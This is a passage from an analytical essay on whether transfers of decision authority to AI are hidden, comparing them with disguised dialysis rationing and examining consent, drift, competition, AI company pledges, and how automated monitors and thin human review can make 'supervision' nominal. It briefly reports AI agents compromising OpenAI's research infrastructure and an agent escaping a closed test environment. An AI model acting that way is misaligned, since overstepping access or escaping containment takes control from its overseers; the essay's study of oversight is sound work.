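In December 2022 the Pew Research Center asked about 11,000 American adults about AI in hiring. Seventy-one per cent opposed letting AI make the final hiring decision, and 7 per cent favoured it. Only 41 per cent opposed letting AI review the applications. A program that reviews applications can eliminate most candidates before a person reads their applications, so the 30-point gap suggests that people care a good deal about who makes the final decision. Bigman and Gray's participants also objected less to a machine that only advised.

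But opposition is weaker than a taboo. Someone who thinks a machine would choose worse employees has an ordinary preference, which she should drop once the machine chooses better ones. To find out whether people hold a sacred value, pollsters would have to ask whether any benefit could make the practice acceptable. Baron and Leshner's results suggest that even some people who said no would soften their position.

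People's behaviour also suggests that they will trade away a good deal of authority. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) describes research on roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. People delegated consequential tasks in more than half of them. But these people had already chosen to use Claude, and they were mostly handing over their own affairs, which they could take back. Delegating in this way does not mean they have agreed to let a machine refuse them dialysis.

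The premise is also less plausible when the gain is lives saved. If an AI system diagnoses cancer better than doctors do, a hospital that lets it decide is trading one sacred value for another, and Tetlock's participants were fairly forgiving of such trades. *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, mentions treatments for diseases among the benefits of AI. An organisation that can truthfully say it is giving up human authority to save lives has less need to hide the trade. The taboo probably matters most where the gain is money or speed and the decision is about somebody else's life, job or liberty.

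### The gain from dropping the check

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday put in by the company's research staff. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours than the staff. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives the score as 51 per cent in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026, but describes it as how often Claude matched the human's judgement, which is weaker evidence than beating it.

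An organisation can get many of these gains by letting AI do the work while people keep the final say. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 coding sessions, people typically made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it.

An organisation that gives up the final say saves the time it would have spent checking. Suppose a task takes a person four hours. An AI system does it almost instantly, but she needs 30 minutes to check the result. In an eight-hour day she used to finish two tasks, and now she finishes 16 with her authority intact. If she cuts each check to three minutes, she finishes 160 but loses most of that authority.

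The premise is only half true of a slow or expensive system, because most of the benefit comes without any loss of authority. It becomes truer as systems improve, because once the work costs almost nothing, checking is the main remaining expense and catches fewer mistakes.

### Would organisations hide the trade?

British officials and doctors disguised the rationing of dialysis for decades, which shows that organisations sometimes hide a trade-off they would be blamed for. This is enough to support a conclusion about what can happen, but not about what usually happens, because there are counterexamples. Congress responded to the Seattle committee by paying for everyone's dialysis, and NICE publishes its price for a year of life.

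Managers would also have to expect blame for handing authority to AI before they had a reason to disguise it. A software company that lets an AI agent change its code without review breaks no taboo among its customers, so it has no reason to keep a human reviewer for show.

All five forms of disguise could work for authority, as the table shows with a public agency that uses a program to decide claims.

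| Disguise | How the region hid a refusal of dialysis | How an agency could hide a loss of authority |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | A committee picks patients in private | The agency never mentions the program |
| Vague language | The rules promise "appropriate" treatment | The agency promises "human oversight" and does not explain what the human can change |
| Relabelling | Doctors record patients as medically unsuitable | Staff call the program's decision a score or a recommendation |
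| Spreading the decision | Many small cuts and delays | Each department lets the program handle one more kind of case |
| A body that need not give reasons | A panel returns 10 names | A second AI system checks the first, and staff accept its verdict unexplained |

These disguises would not work equally well. Employees know when a program makes the decisions, and some talk to reporters, as Cigna's former doctors did. Relabelling can be challenged in court, where SCHUFA failed to persuade judges that it had only produced a number. Spreading the decision over many steps is probably the hardest to expose, because each step may be sensible and no document records the whole transfer. A reporter trying to learn when the agency gave up its authority would find forty memos, each about a minor category of claim.

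### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

The region could not treat 25 patients with 10 machines, and buying more machines would have left it short of something else. Even honest officials have to ration, but nobody has to let an AI system decide. A hospital can leave the decision to people and accept that it will be slower, more expensive or sometimes worse. Disguising a transfer of authority to AI is therefore harder to excuse, because officials cannot claim that every alternative was tragic. Exposure could also end the practice altogether, whereas exposing one method of rationing only leads to another.

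The contrast is weaker where human attention is scarce. If doctors use AI to write ten times as many requests for treatment, an insurer with the same number of reviewers has to ration their time. It could hire more reviewers, just as the region could have bought more machines.

A second difference is that rationing has victims who are easier to identify. When a patient goes without dialysis, her family can call a newspaper. Someone harmed by an AI system's bad decision can complain too, but she will complain about the mistake, not about the loss of human authority. A director who signs without looking loses just as much authority when the system decides well, but then nobody has a mistake to complain about. Everyone who might have wanted a human to decide has lost a little, and most of them will never notice. Harsher rationing produces more victims and so more chances of a scandal, but a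 better AI system produces fewer, so the transfer would be easiest to miss where the system is most reliable.

Medicine is also a misleading guide to what happens after a hidden trade-off is exposed. The British doctors who turned patients away could still choose to accept patients, and did so once the money arrived. An organisation that has delegated its decisions to AI for ten years may have nobody left who knows how to make them. Kasneci and Kasneci list this loss as a mark of hidden failures, which "weaken the human and institutional mechanisms" that would have caught the errors.

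For now, people can usually take the decision back from AI. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In August it placed further restrictions on a model called Astra. The following week, the computing power that staff devoted to models of that class fell by 59.2 per cent, but OpenAI reports that increased use of other models offset about 85 per cent of the drop. Its managers could clearly stop work on a particular model, but slowing the whole enterprise would have required a separate decision about how to use the computers.

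### Consent, drift and competition

Even if authority has passed to an AI system and nobody announced it, disguise may not be the reason. Three other explanations need considering.

People might have openly consented to give AI authority. For example, a legislature could debate whether a program should decide small tax disputes, vote for it, and have "decided by computer" printed on every letter. Danaher's proposal for tragic choices would come close to this kind of open consent if people could also see how the machine weighs those choices. Authority would pass to AI by an open decision, so the case would not be an example of authority passing in disguise.

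People might instead have drifted into giving AI authority. Ji borrows the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting for a future and drifting into it through inertia, circumstance or procedural momentum, and adds that AI can preserve the outward signs of a choice while people drift. Kasneci and Kasneci describe one way this could happen, "calibration debt", in which each satisfactory result leads people to rely on a system a little more and serious failures are too rare to correct them. Suppose the region's medical director reads every file in January. The ranking is always sensible, so by December she reads only one in ten, without having felt any taboo or hidden anything.

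The third explanation is competition. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power or any sudden leap in what AI can do. People have this influence partly through votes and purchases, and partly because governments and companies need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As machines become more competitive in each role, that need shrinks. A government that raised most of its revenue from automated companies could keep holding elections and still have less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

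On this account, authority can pass to AI without anyone hiding anything. A hospital with careful reviewers loses money to one without them, and the managers of both may say publicly that they regret it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore explain why authority would pass even in a society with no taboo about it. They describe a mechanism but do not measure how far it has gone. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while people were still better at some of the work, employers and governments would continue to need them.

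The four explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Wording | Published figures | Review time | When outsiders learn the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguise | Stresses the human role even as practice changes | Leave out review times and corrections | Falls, but the signature stays | Outrage, followed by reform or better hiding |
| Open consent | States what the machine decides | Include unflattering ones | Short or absent, and everyone knows it | Little surprise |
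| Drift | Out of date | Nobody has collected them | Falls slowly, and nobody notices | Surprise, and often a quick correction |
| Competition | Regrets the pace and points to rivals | Appear if rivals or regulators also publish | Falls fastest where rivals are strongest | Wide agreement that something is wrong, but no organisation changes alone |

A fall in review time is poor evidence for disguise, because drift and competition could also cause it. A better test compares decisions the public cares about with decisions it doesn't. If competition alone explains the fall, we would expect a company to drop useless reviewers everywhere. If the company is disguising a transfer of authority, we would expect it to drop them from internal work but keep them, without any power, on the letters that refuse people treatment. Insurers keep a doctor's name on their refusals, but many states require one,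 so this doesn't show which explanation is right. Stronger evidence would be a company that keeps a powerless reviewer where no law requires it to.

The explanations can also work together. A manager may reduce checks because of competition and keep quiet about it because of the taboo. Drift can also become disguise, as when a director realises that she reads only one file in ten but goes on signing all of them as reviewed.

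### What the AI companies have promised

AI companies are a useful test case because they use AI to build more capable AI, so any authority they give up to it could affect everyone else's. Their leaders have also discussed this directly. In November 2026, Altman said that control could pass to AI by accident or by design and called handing it over a "terrible idea", according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). On 30 November, he and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" (AI far more capable than people) than surrender humanity's control over its own future.

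People talk this way about sacred values, refusing the trade whatever they are offered. The proposal that came with the refusal is more flexible. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. Altman and Brockman did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

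An absolute promise with an unspecified limit resembles the promise of dialysis for every "appropriate" patient, but Downes goes too far. Altman and Brockman suggested that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. That condition concerns actual power, and a company could fail it. Leaving a number blank is also reasonable in a first proposal to rivals who have not yet agreed to anything. The promise will be easier to judge when a company reaches a limit and has to decide whether to wait.

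### What Anthropic's 26 per cent measures

Anthropic reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. A Reuters report on KSL, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, puts the starting point at 1 per cent in March. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

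According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), AI "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. This is the level below full autonomy on the scale Anthropic used, which comes from the research group Epoch AI and starts at no AI involvement. Anthropic gathered about 15,000 tasks from internal records and grouped them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Anthropic's reliance on its own AI to judge how much of the work AI was leading is a reason for caution about the exact percentage.

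Anthropic's publication of these figures counts against the simplest kind of disguise. A company that wanted to hide the transfer would not announce that the share had risen more than twenty-five-fold in six months. Anthropic also published the unflattering estimate, which it called conservative, that only about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week went to safety work. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the numbers as a way for the public to see what happens inside AI companies. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

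METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has already disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support the claim that its models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research. A later review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact confidential information from the later review, but METR could disclose whether anything had been redacted and whether the findings depended on it.

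That is a better safeguard than any British kidney patient had, but it depends on the company's cooperation. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence on automated AI research as almost wholly dependent on "patchy, voluntary" releases by companies. A company can also change the standard. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report replaced simple definitions of the risk thresholds with more specific ones. Specific definitions are harder to fudge, but a company should expect questions if it rewrites a threshold at about the time its models may have crossed it.

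### Could "supervision" be the disguise?

A company can be open about how much work AI does but vague about how much authority people keep. Anthropic's percentage measures only the work. A researcher who sets the goal, reads Claude's plan and sometimes rejects it has authority over research that Claude leads. One who glances at a finished result because 40 more are waiting has authority in name only, though this could also count as supervision.

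About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Automated monitors screened every action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 of the month's roughly one billion decisions. Other monitors examined finished work and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week. People then reviewed roughly the 50 most serious, or about one in 2,000 of those flagged.

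Researchers presumably also look at the work they asked for, so those 50 are probably not the whole of human supervision. Nobody could read a billion decisions, so some automatic screening is unavoidable. But people who depend on monitors to choose what they see are in the same position as the insurance reviewer whose system picks out the doubtful files for her. Whether they have authority depends on how many serious problems the monitors miss, and we can't infer that from a low rate of blocking.

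OpenAI has published data that come closer to measuring authority. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also says that people still set research priorities and decide whether to expand, pause or release a system. In its data, high-level planning makes up very little of what its agents write. These findings are mildly reassuring, but an intervention may do no more than rescue an agent that is stuck. The amount of text is also a poor guide to who decides, because a decision to stop one project and start another can be written in a few words.

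The word "supervision" may well be accurate today and become a disguise later. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher working "under human supervision" by March 2028. Suppose 100 researchers spend all their time, 4,000 hours a week, supervising 1,000 tasks, so that each task gets four hours of attention a week. If the number of tasks grows to 10,000 and the staff stays the same, each gets 24 minutes, and at 100,000 each gets less than two and a half minutes. Throughout this growth, a company could publish the share of work that AI leads and correctly describe all of it as supervised. Readers would see the change only if the company also published the hours of supervision per task or how often supervisors reject a plan.

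### A race that nobody can stop alone

Of the four explanations, competition best fits what the companies say. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who increasingly think they cannot safely slow down on their own and want governments, rivals or outside institutions to restrain everyone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called racing forward regardless of the consequences "absurd" given the stakes. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was leaving Anthropic, wrote that neither his company nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The disguise theory predicts that these people would keep quiet about the trade-off, but they are complaining about it in public.

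Open consent fits less well, because publishing a figure is not the same as getting the public's agreement. A reader who learns that Claude leads 26 per cent of Anthropic's research has no vote on whether it should lead 50 per cent. Both companies have, however, called for public debate, and OpenAI says that whether to proceed must depend on "informed democratic choices".

Competition can also serve as an excuse, because a race, like a shortage, looks less like a choice when it is presented as a fact about the world. Constantin reports OpenAI's statement that in September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, "at a real competitive cost". So the company could stop, even knowing that this would put it at a disadvantage. It can fairly reply that a long pause by one company might only hand the lead to a less careful one,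 which is why it wants shared rules. That reply is much weaker for the companies and governments as a group, since together they could slow the race if they accepted the losses, much as British governments could have paid to treat nearly every kidney patient.
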